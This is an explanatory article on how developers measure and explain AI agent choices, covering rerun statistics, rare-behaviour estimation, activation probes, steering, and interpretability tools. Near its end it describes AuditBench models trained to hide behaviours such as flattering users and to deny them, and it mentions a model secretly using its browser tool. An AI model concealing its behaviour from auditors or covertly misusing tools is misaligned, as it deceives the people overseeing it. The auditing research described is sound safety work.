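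*Bridge Evidence* attributes any later difference to the missing document alone. This is valid only if the run would have repeated exactly with the document present. Two runs with the same documents can differ because of new random draws, or rounding that depends on other users' requests, so the developer has to compare many runs with the document to many without it. Suppose that deleting supplier B's delivery promise raises orders from supplier A from 70 in 100 runs to 85 in 100. The standard error of that difference is about 6 percentage points, so the promise probably mattered, but its true effect could easily be half the observed 15 points or one and a half times as large.

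### Behavior too rare to appear in testing

Measuring how often a behavior occurs takes many runs when the behavior is rare. If it occurs with probability *p* per run, the chance of never seeing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*. So after *n* runs without an occurrence, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

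A behavior that occurs once in 100,000 uses will appear about ten times in a million uses. A developer who tests 10,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it, and ruling out that rate takes about 300,000 clean runs. At a dollar per run, checking one agent for one kind of mistake would cost $300,000, and the result applies only to situations like those in the test.

A developer who has the weights can reduce this cost by making the rare behavior common. Angell and colleagues did so by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations, in this case one that makes refusals less likely. The steered model produces harmful answers far too often, but the developer can correct for this because both models' probabilities for any given answer are known. The estimated rate is

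(1/*k*) Σᵢ [*p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)] *h*(*x*ᵢ),

where *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are answers from the steered model, *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and steered models give each answer, and *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. If the steered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an occurrence.

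With this technique, called importance sampling, 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It can fail if the original model can go wrong in a way that the steered model almost never does. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one context may be of little use in another.

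In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) cover many different requests by extrapolating from the riskiest ones in a small test. For each test request, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows a given behavior. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one request in *n* reaches or exceeds. They found that −log *Q*(*n*) shrinks by about the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold, so they fit this trend to the ten requests with the highest probabilities and extend it to larger *n*.

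For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing the behavior, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in requests, it will be about 2.7 for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 1.8 for the riskiest in 100,000. That last request should produce the behavior about 1.7% of the time, even though no request in the test came close to that rate.

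Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for help making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a problem, but not to certify that a model is safe. The forecasts depend heavily on the ten riskiest requests that happened to be in the sample, and they are valid only if the test requests are typical of those users will send.

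Outsiders can do something similar without the weights. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) break a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. To estimate how often a model writes extremely long answers, they generate random prompts, keep those with the longest answers, make small changes to them, and keep the changed versions whose answers are still at least that long. If each round keeps the top tenth, three rounds reach answers so long that only about 1 in 1,000 random prompts would produce them. As few as 200 answers were enough to estimate the probability of extreme cases, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompts are strings of tokens picked by a formula, unlike anything a customer would type, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

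Both methods rely on milder or less likely versions of a behavior as evidence of the rare one. Suppose an agent buys from the more expensive supplier only when a certain phrase appears in a quote, and otherwise behaves perfectly. Unless the phrase appears in the test, there is no trend to extend and no prompt that partly triggers the behavior.

Real conversations are a better guide to real use, and OpenAI has many of them. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then counted how often the replies showed 20 kinds of misbehavior and compared this with how often the same kinds occurred after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

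Predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). Among misbehaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, it was no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, mainly because many rates barely changed.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model secretly uses its web browser tool as a calculator, according to AlgeriaTech. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, they reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Some of the rates were still wrong, because the test setup, including its tools, didn't fully match the live system. They estimate that without this mismatch, the largest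 error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

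## When a readable signal is a decision

A developer can rerun an agent to measure how often it makes a choice, without looking inside it. A probe of the agent's activations might predict the choice sooner. If it can predict which supplier the agent will order from before the agent writes a word, the developer could stop a bad order early. Saying that the agent has already decided by then combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

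### Four claims about one signal

Let *a* be a signal measured inside the chooser at some moment, *c* the input so far, and *y* the choice that follows.

- **The signal predicts the choice.** Knowing *a* gives better predictions than knowing only how common each option is, so *P*(*y* | *a*) differs from *P*(*y*).
- **The signal adds to the input.** A rule that receives both *a* and *c* predicts *y* better than the best rule that receives only *c*.
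- **The signal helps cause the choice.** If someone changes *a* and leaves everything else as it was, the probabilities of the options change.
- **The choice is settled.** From the chooser's state at that moment, almost every way that events could continue leads to the same option. A researcher might require 95% of reruns to agree.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. The headaches that predict a Parkinson's patient's improvement don't cause it. A signal that raises the chance of choosing supplier A from 50% to 60% helps cause the choice but leaves it far from settled.

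Applying the claim about added information to a language model takes some care, because before the model writes its first token, its activations depend only on the context and the weights. Someone with both could work out everything the activations contain. The useful comparison is between the probe and a rule that uses the text but not the activations. If that rule predicts equally well, the probe may be detecting a property of the request.

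A rerun at temperature 0 can't show that a choice is settled. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that restarting such a run from any midpoint reproduces the rest of it. Every choice would therefore look settled from the first token. A researcher has to look at the model's probabilities instead, or rerun the model with new random draws.

Brain decoders usually show only that a signal predicts the choice. Soon and colleagues' decoder did better than guessing, and nothing on the screen favored left or right. But if the woman tends to alternate, the decoder might be picking up a trace of her last press, so it should be compared with a rule that predicts from her past presses alone. A scanner records activity without changing it, so it can't test whether the signal causes the choice. And 60% accuracy several seconds ahead doesn't show that the press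 was already settled, which would take reruns to establish.

### Predicting a tool call before any reasoning

The closest AI counterpart to the button-press studies is *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether a model has chosen to use a tool before it starts reasoning about the request. It studied Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two open-weight models that write out their reasoning before they act.

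They used two sets of tasks. In the first, When2Call, each task is a user's request with a list of tools, which may be empty. The model should call a tool in about 57% of these tasks. In the rest, it should answer directly, ask for more information or explain that the tools can't help. The second set, from the BFCL benchmark, mixes simple requests that a listed tool can handle with requests that no listed tool fits.

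The team let each model respond, noted whether it called a tool, and saved its activations at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to just after the last. For each position and each of several layers, they fitted a probe of the form

*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*w* · *x*)),

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of fitted coefficients, and *p* is the estimated probability of a tool call. Like Soon and colleagues, they tested each probe on examples left out of the fitting, a fifth at a time.

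They scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where the model called a tool than to a randomly chosen case where it didn't. It is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one, and it doesn't depend on how common tool calls are. It also tends to be higher than accuracy. If the two groups are equally large and their scores follow bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to an accuracy of 82%, and 0.95 to 88%.

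Before the models had written any reasoning, the probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both sets of tasks, and above 0.95 in three of the four settings. It fell sharply about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then climbed to nearly 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning agreed with its final prediction more than 80% of the time, and the final prediction almost always matched what the model did.

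Esakkiraja and colleagues then tested causation by steering. They averaged the activations before tool calls (μ₊) and before other responses (μ₋), both taken just before the reasoning began, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations at one layer:

*x*′ = *x* + α(μ₊ − μ₋).

A positive α pushes the model toward a tool call and a negative one pushes it away. They tried each direction on 100 new tasks where the model had originally done the opposite. At the strongest setting, these shares of the choices flipped:

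| Model and tasks | From tool call to no call | From no call to tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered with a direction of similar size from an unrelated task, in which models judge statements true or false. This flipped 0% of choices in every setting, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance of the activations.

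The steered models often wrote reasons for their new choice. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and its only tool controlled the volume, the model normally replied that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it wrote that the user might want the volume tool, then set the volume to 100.

The flips are good evidence that the direction influences tool calls. They are weaker evidence that the signal present before the reasoning does, because the team applied the push both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its response. The push during the response might have caused most of the flips. Qwen3-4B can also answer without reasoning, and in that mode the same steering flipped only 18% and 29% of its When2Call choices, compared with 49% and 62% when it reasoned. That difference would be odd if the reasoning merely justified a choice the model had already made.

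### Does the probe detect a decision or the prompt?

If a user asks for the weather in Oslo and the model's list of tools includes a weather tool, almost any competent model will call that tool. Someone who had never seen the model could predict this from the request. A probe that only detects whether a listed tool fits the request would score well on these tasks, even if the model made its choice much later.

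Models do represent this kind of information. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a task needs a tool, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. The probes worked even when the model didn't act on the information. In most benchmarks, needing a tool and calling one usually coincide, so we can't tell from a high score which of the two a probe detects. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) improves on this by fitting separate probes to the need for a tool and to the model's actual call. The most informative cases are those where the model needs a tool but doesn't call one, or calls one it doesn't need.

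A text-only baseline is a more general check. The researcher fits a second rule to the same examples and choices, using only the words of the prompt. If the probe scores 0.95 and the text-only rule scores 0.94, the probe may be detecting little more than the wording of the request. If the text-only rule scores 0.65, the activations provide information that this rule couldn't extract from the words. Esakkiraja and colleagues' main results don't include such a baseline, so their scores above 0.90 show that the activations predict the choices, but not how much they add to the text.

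*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) compares a probe with a text-only rule on a similar choice. Qwen3-8B follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak up, for example to correct a mistake, or stay silent. The text-only rule used word frequencies, giving more weight to words that are rare in other conversations. Before the model began reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.664 and the text-only rule's was 0.631, a difference well within the margin of error. After the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.976. In this case, the model seems to have formed its choice while reasoning.

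Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to give its decision immediately. At the end of the prompt, a probe on this version's activations scored 0.997, while the text-only rule scored 0.621. The activations clearly improved the prediction, but the next token was the decision itself, so the activations had to contain it by then.

Other studies have run similar checks. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports on probes that tracked the state of a task, such as a file's current lock setting, while an agent worked on it. The probes did little better than a word-frequency rule. Such a rule doesn't capture the text's meaning, so a probe can beat it simply because the model's activations do. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a stronger control. Its main probe predicted which kind of response a model with 70 billion parameters would give. The control probe predicted the larger model's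 response type from the activations of a much smaller model, which was given the same prompts but never produced the responses.

| Prediction | Probe | Control that sees only the prompt | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak or stay silent, before reasoning (Mendi and Bent) | 0.664 | 0.631 | AUROC |
| The same choice, in a model trained to answer at once (Mendi and Bent) | 0.997 | 0.621 | AUROC |
| State of a task (*Computation, Not Memory*) | 0.79 | 0.77 | balanced accuracy |
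| Kind of response (*From Behavior to Mechanism*) | up to 0.87 | 0.72 | balanced accuracy |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies for each category, so a probe can't score well by always predicting the most common one. The small model's 0.72 shows how well the large model's behavior could be predicted from the prompts alone. Some of the remaining gap may exist because the larger model represents the same prompt in more detail.

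A signal can influence a model's choice even if it adds little information beyond the text. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which tool a model picks from a list in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. They averaged the activations from two or three example requests for each tool, then assigned a new request to the tool with the most similar average. A separate program that saw only the request identified the right tool about as well. Yet when they changed the activations to steer eight models from one tool toward another, 56% to 78% of the calls switched to the intended tool, depending on the model. Random changes of the same size switched at most 3 of 210 calls.

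Steering never worked between near-synonyms such as "send_email" and "send_message", whose averages were almost the same. This matters for prediction because a probe is most useful when the options are close. The agent's choice between two similar paper suppliers may be more like the email case than like a choice between a weather tool and a calculator.

Researchers can also rule out a request's topic as an explanation by holding it fixed. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) describes pairs of prompts that differ by one verb, where one verb leads Qwen3-8B to call a tool and the other leads it to answer in text. The study traces the difference to a pattern of activations at the last token of the prompt. This is good evidence about what causes the calls, but a text-only rule based on the verbs could also predict the calls.

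Reruns allow a cleaner test. If a developer runs one prompt 100 times with different seeds, the activations at the end of the prompt are the same every time, apart from rounding, so a probe at that position must make the same prediction in every run. If the model calls the tool in 60 of the runs, the probe can at best estimate that probability and can't be used to identify which 60. The count also directly measures how settled the choice was before the reasoning began. The choice was close to settled if it came out the same way in 99 of 100 runs, but not if it split 60 to 40, however high the probe's AUROC across different prompts.

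### How often reasoning changes the answer

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether models settle on an answer before they explain it. Five models, none specially trained to reason, answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, an action is socially acceptable, a statement about sports is plausible, or a conclusion follows from some premises. The team fitted each probe to 500 examples and tested it on another 500, using activations from the last token before the reasoning.

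They also tried two changes to the reasoning, each on 50 questions that the model had answered correctly. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with a slightly edited version that pointed to the wrong answer, many more answers changed.

| Task | AUROC before reasoning, across the models | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
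|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 18–40% |

The probes did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally improved the models' accuracy the most. This suggests that the models worked out many of those answers while reasoning.

The probes also tracked more than the correct answer. The smallest Qwen model got only 67% of the anachronism questions right when it reasoned, so a predictor who knew every correct answer would have matched the model's answers 67% of the time. The probe's AUROC of 0.988 means it also predicted most of the model's mistakes. A text-only rule fitted to the model's own answers might learn some of the same mistakes, so it would still be worth comparing the probe with such a rule.

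Anachronism answers were almost perfectly predictable, yet misleading reasoning overturned more than half of them in every model. The answers were close to settled only as long as the model wrote its own reasoning. This condition matters for an agent that reads web pages between its first thought and its order, because a page can supply arguments the model would not have written itself.

Steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than steering in random directions of the same size. The random directions also flipped many answers, often nearly 50%, as one would expect if a strong enough disturbance reduces the model to guessing. Some steered models invented facts to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others gave correct facts and then a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Cox and colleagues steered every token after the prompt,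 including the answer, and acknowledge that part of the effect may come from steering the answer tokens directly.

The same steering had a negligible effect on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. On the anachronism questions, the probe predicted this model's answers with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering along the probe's direction worked no better than steering in a random direction. Cox and colleagues suspect that the model relies more on what it writes, but this way of steering may not suit it.

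Useful information can even be present in a model without helping it at all. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave a model a bracket-matching task that requires tracking the number of open brackets. Probes recovered the count with 82% accuracy, but the model got none of the answers right.

Another way to find out when an answer forms is to interrupt the model and ask for it. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence, inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, and had the model answer at once. This counterfactual test needs no probe and changes only where the reasoning stops.

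For Qwen3-4B, the forced answer changed during the reasoning in 32% of queries, averaged over four kinds of task. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens of reasoning on average. But how often the answer changed varied greatly by task. Five models were tested, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort. When they had to choose one tool from a list, the choice at every step matched the choice made with no reasoning in 87% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and effort level. On mathematics problems with numerical answers, the answers matched at every step in only 8% to 31% of cases.

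The result for tool choice supports Esakkiraja and colleagues' view that models often make such choices before they reason. It also fits a simpler explanation, that most requests in these tests had one obviously suitable tool, so reasoning would rarely change the choice for a model or a person. A forced answer also shows only what the model would say if stopped at that point. A model that leans 55% toward supplier A might name A when interrupted, but switch to another supplier if allowed to reason for three more sentences.

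Zhang and colleagues measured the leaning itself. They asked Qwen3-4B questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it give its verdict at the end of a short written response. At each token before the verdict, they computed

δ = log *P*(yes) − log *P*(no),

using the probabilities the model would give to each verdict if it came next. They counted the model as committed from the first point where δ favored the eventual answer by at least 2, which corresponds to about 88% confidence, and never switched sides afterwards. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the answer appeared, in responses where the answer came after about 37 to 54 tokens. In one version of the task the model was right only 84% of the time, but its leaning just before the verdict always matched the answer it gave, right or wrong.

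This definition can only be applied in hindsight, because nobody can know that δ won't switch again. Zhang and colleagues also used temperature 0, so they followed one path per question and didn't test whether random sampling would have led to the same answer. When they steered the activations, δ shifted as intended, but the final answers didn't reliably flip.

### The final answer or the next name

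A model that reasons about several options writes their names while reasoning. Just before it writes "supplier B", its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe could detect this information and appear to have found the model's choice, even if the sentence goes on to reject supplier B.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the two possibilities. They gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles with several candidate answers and kept only the runs where it reached the right one. In 353 of these runs, the model named a wrong candidate before first naming the right one. They fitted two probes of the same design at the token just before that wrong name, one to predict the next candidate named and the other to predict the final answer.

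The first probe was right 96.6% of the time, compared with a chance level of 23.4%. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, barely above its chance level of 18.6%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the two probes were right 86.7% and 24.0% of the time. The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before that point, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

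A probe may find nothing because it is a poor probe. To check this, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. At a tenth of its full strength, this signal raised the probe's accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B to 31.7%, so the probe could have detected a real signal of that kind and size. The model may still have held the answer in some other form.

In an exploratory experiment, Han and colleagues also replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, almost the same as the 0.3% with no replacement. They decline to conclude that the final answer is independent of these activations, partly because they had set no threshold in advance for how small an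 effect would count as none. A separate attempt at steering failed a basic check and changed none of 400 answers.

Their paper also includes a clear counterexample. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice exam questions after a long stretch of reasoning, and a different kind of probe used all the activations up to each point. The probe's accuracy was 63 percentage points above the baseline for the final answer, but only 23 points above it for the next option the model would mention. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%. It also did well before the model had mentioned any options.

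The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed between the two experiments, so nobody knows which difference reversed the result. Han and colleagues tried to find out by testing two models on both tasks, but their probes for the next mention didn't train reliably on the puzzles. They therefore don't present either pattern as a general rule about reasoning models. They add that a probe's failure to train isn't evidence that the information is missing.

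The challenge gives an obvious explanation for Esakkiraja and colleagues' nearly perfect scores at the end of the reasoning, where the model has usually written its conclusion and is about to act on it. It doesn't explain their scores above 0.90 at the start, because the next token there begins the reasoning, not a tool call. The prompt remains the main alternative explanation for those scores.

### What more access can and cannot fix

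Full access to a model's weights and activations makes most of these tests possible. A developer can add an exact pattern to one layer at one token, compare its effect with that of hundreds of random patterns of the same size, plant a known signal to check a probe, or swap activations between two runs. Brain scientists can stimulate neurons in animals, but they can't rerun the same moment to see what the brain would have done without the stimulation. A developer can run the model with and without a change as many times as needed.

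Whether a model solves a problem depends heavily on the problem's difficulty as well as on the model's progress, and running more problems makes a probe's score more precise without separating the two. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, used a probe on a model's activations after only four tokens of reasoning to predict whether it would solve a mathematics problem, with an AUROC of 0.84. The probe predicted success, not which answer the model would give. Half the problems were easy and half were hard, and Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. Given these rates, predicting from the group alone would give an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 among easy problems alone and 0.72 among hard ones, so it detected more than the grouping, but much less than 0.84 seems to suggest.

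Mendi and Bent found a similar problem in their own data. Many of the moments when the assistant should speak came from specially written scenarios, while many of the silent moments came from ordinary background chat. A probe could therefore score well by telling the two kinds of conversation apart. They avoided this by comparing examples within the same kind of scenario.

Probes also often fail on new kinds of input. Mendi and Bent found that a probe fitted to three-line conversations did little better than chance on full ones. A new probe fitted to the full conversations worked, so the information was still there in a different form. Zhang and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they reworded their questions. A probe fitted to several wordings together worked well on all of them, but a probe did worse on a wording that was left out of its fitting.

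A developer can refit a probe once examples of a new kind of input are available, but may not recognize the input as new the first time it appears. Suppose a developer trains a probe on the paper-buying agent using thousands of orders in which the suppliers differed only in price and delivery time. If one supplier then offers a refund for switching, the probe will still produce a score, but the score won't show whether it still predicts the agent's order. The developer can check by running copies of the agent from that point and comparing their orders with the probe's prediction.

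## Having every number without an explanation

A developer who runs copies of the paper-buying agent to check a probe learns which supplier the agent tends to choose, but not why. Someone can record every number inside a system and still be unable to predict what it will do, or predict what it will do without understanding it.

Access is the ability to measure and change every part of a system. Prediction is saying what the system will do before it does it. Explanation is harder to define. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, suggests that an explanation should be shorter than a list of all the weights and activations, and should lead to new experiments that turn out as expected.

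The recordings in ZAPBench covered most of a zebrafish's brain, yet many of the forecasts barely beat simple baselines. Running a copy of an agent can predict its choice without explaining it. A developer who knows that the agent rates two suppliers equally and picks one at random can explain the choice, but can't predict it without the seed for the random draw.

### A chip studied as if it were a brain

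Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether the usual methods of neuroscience could explain a system if they had complete data. They needed a system that people already understood so they could check the results, and chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Other researchers had removed the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches, connect. A simulation built from this wiring gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, without noise.

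Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviors. They simulated ten seconds of each as it started up, with nobody playing.

They began with lesions, the equivalent of studying patients with brain damage. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Forcing a transistor on made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two games for 200, and stopped only one for 186. The transistors form simple circuits, such as one that adds two numbers, and none is specialized for a game, but a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors.

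Jonas and Kording next computed tuning curves, which show how a neuron's firing rate changes with some property of the outside world. They treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike and compared the spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors showed strong tuning to brightness, though none of the five they present has a direct role in setting it. The tuning probably arose because both the transistors' activity and the picture differed between stages of the game.

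The wiring analysis sorted transistors into types by their connections. It found some real groups, including transistors that store information between steps, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups didn't reveal what the chip computes. The team also used Granger causality to look for influences between regions. In this test, region X influences region Y if adding X's past activity to Y's own improves a forecast of Y. The test correctly found that the registers, which hold the numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But it missed the influence in the other direction during Pitfall, and during Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

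Finally, they reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns. One closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but knowing that they exist explains little about what the chip does with the data it reads.

An electrical engineering student could explain the chip much better. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on a circuit such as the adder, then stores the result and fetches the next instruction. None of the methods can produce an explanation like this. They find parts that a game needs, or that vary together, but an adder takes part in so many operations that comparing whole games doesn't reveal its function. The simulation produces every picture correctly, so it predicts the chip's behavior perfectly, but it doesn't explain how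 the chip works.

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from chips. A small team designed the 6502 in a few years, whereas brains evolved, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. Methods that fail on one might work on the other. But many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small, deterministic and made of only one kind of part. The study is therefore good evidence that complete data isn't enough to make these methods work. It doesn't show that a system with thousands of parts can't be understood, because engineers understand this one. Jonas and Kording expect more from experiments that isolate one operation, and from better theories. For example, someone who suspected that the chip contained adders could look for one.

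Lindsay proposes testing neuroscience's tools on artificial neural networks, which resemble brains more than a chip does. Their units add up weighted inputs from many others, and they learn their tasks. Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. Lindsay considers this an advantage because researchers who know the answer may steer their analysis toward it. Researchers check a result by running another experiment. Suppose a network recognizes handwritten digits in noisy images, and an analysis separates activity that reflects the digit from activity that reflects the noise. If the separation is right, removing the noise-related activity should improve recognition.

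Such tests have already cast doubt on tuning curves. Lindsay cites several studies in which the selectivity of single units mattered much less to a network's performance than neuroscientists had assumed, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance.

### The worm's wiring

The worm *C. elegans* is the nearest living equivalent of the chip. John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published the wiring diagram of its 302 neurons in 1986, after tracing them through thousands of electron microscope images. Forty years later, nobody can predict from that diagram alone what a worm will do next.

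The chip's wiring was enough to run three games because researchers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. The worm's diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how each neuron responds. Jonas and Kording note that working out those responses would require knowing, among other things, each neuron's chemical transmitter, its ion channels and the electrical behavior of each synapse.

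A language model is like the chip in this respect. Anyone with its weights can run it, but understanding what it computes is much harder.

### Why activations are hard to read

A feature is a property that a model represents, such as whether a supplier offers refunds. The model usually represents a feature as a pattern across many activations, and each activation takes part in many features. A developer looking for a single activation that stands for the refund offer therefore probably won't find one.

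A model with only two activations could store three features this way:

- low price: (1, 0)
- fast delivery: (−0.5, 0.87)
- refund offer: (−0.5, −0.87)

Activations of (−0.5, 0.87) mean that the supplier delivers fast. But the first activation changes with all three features, so its value alone is ambiguous. If all three features are present at equal strength, they cancel out to (0, 0), the same as if none were present. The scheme works only when few features are present at once.

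Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It works much better with longer lists. Qwen3.5-4B's main pathway has 2,560 activations per layer for each token. Two random patterns of that length typically overlap by about 1/√2560, or 0.02, on a scale where 1 means they are identical. A model can therefore store far more than 2,560 features with little interference, if most are absent at any one time.

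Brains have the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ba, 2025) gives the example of dopamine neurons that respond both to how valuable an event is and to how much it stands out.

### Tools for reading activations

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It is a small network that learns a dictionary of patterns, usually many more than there are activations, and describes each list of activations *x* as a sum of a few of them:

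*x* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ,

where *d*ᵢ is a pattern in the dictionary, *f*ᵢ is how strongly it is present, and *b* is a constant. In a common version, training minimizes

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ,

where *x̂* is the reconstruction and no *f*ᵢ can be negative. The first term penalizes errors, and the second pushes most of the *f*ᵢ to zero. A person or another AI model then looks at the texts where a pattern is strongest and gives it a label, such as "refund policies". The label is a guess, and the dictionary can have gaps. Ba, whose team uses related networks on brain recordings, asks whether the extracted components are the true ones at all.

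An attribution graph is meant to show how features lead to an output. Researchers replace some of the model's layers with a stand-in that does nearly the same computation using dictionary features. For a single prompt, they calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the score of the next token, then remove the weakest links. For the paper-buying agent, the graph might contain an arrow from "refund policies" to "better offer" and another from "better offer" to supplier B's name. The graph applies only to that prompt, and its accuracy depends on how closely the stand-in matches the model.

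Anthropic admits in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that these tools "don't speak for themselves". Its researchers have since trained language models to describe activations in sentences. No one has correct descriptions to check these against, so Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues use a pair of models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One model writes a description of a list of activations, and the other tries to reconstruct the list from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, and the reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

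In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A text description of Claude's activations at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The team rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to Claude's own activations. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, so the description had captured something that influenced the next line.

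The descriptions also contain false statements, such as naming a king whom the text never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a critique on the AI Alignment Forum, tests how well good reconstruction indicates that a description is true. It compares two pairs of models trained to describe the activations of Qwen2.5-7B. One pair started from Claude's honest guesses about what the activations represent, and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the first pair recovered 70% of the variance in the activations and the second recovered 68%. Yet only 7.6% of the first pair's claims about the text were true, and only 0.7% of the second pair's.

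The descriptions may have reconstructed the activations well because even the false ones usually quoted the latest token correctly. The descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations were much better, but while 64% of their claims about themes were true, only 24% of their claims about details were. A developer who reads that the agent is "worried about supplier B's delivery" should treat this as a lead to check.

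### Does looking inside improve predictions?

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a good theoretical reason to look inside a model. Two models can behave identically in every test while computing their answers differently, so no analysis of their outputs can tell them apart, but an analysis of their activations might. Results from 2026 are mixed on whether current tools can do this in practice.

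In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring a country, and to avoid admitting them. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which used only the model's outputs. With this tool, a helper model wrote many varied passages for the investigated model to continue outside the usual chat format.

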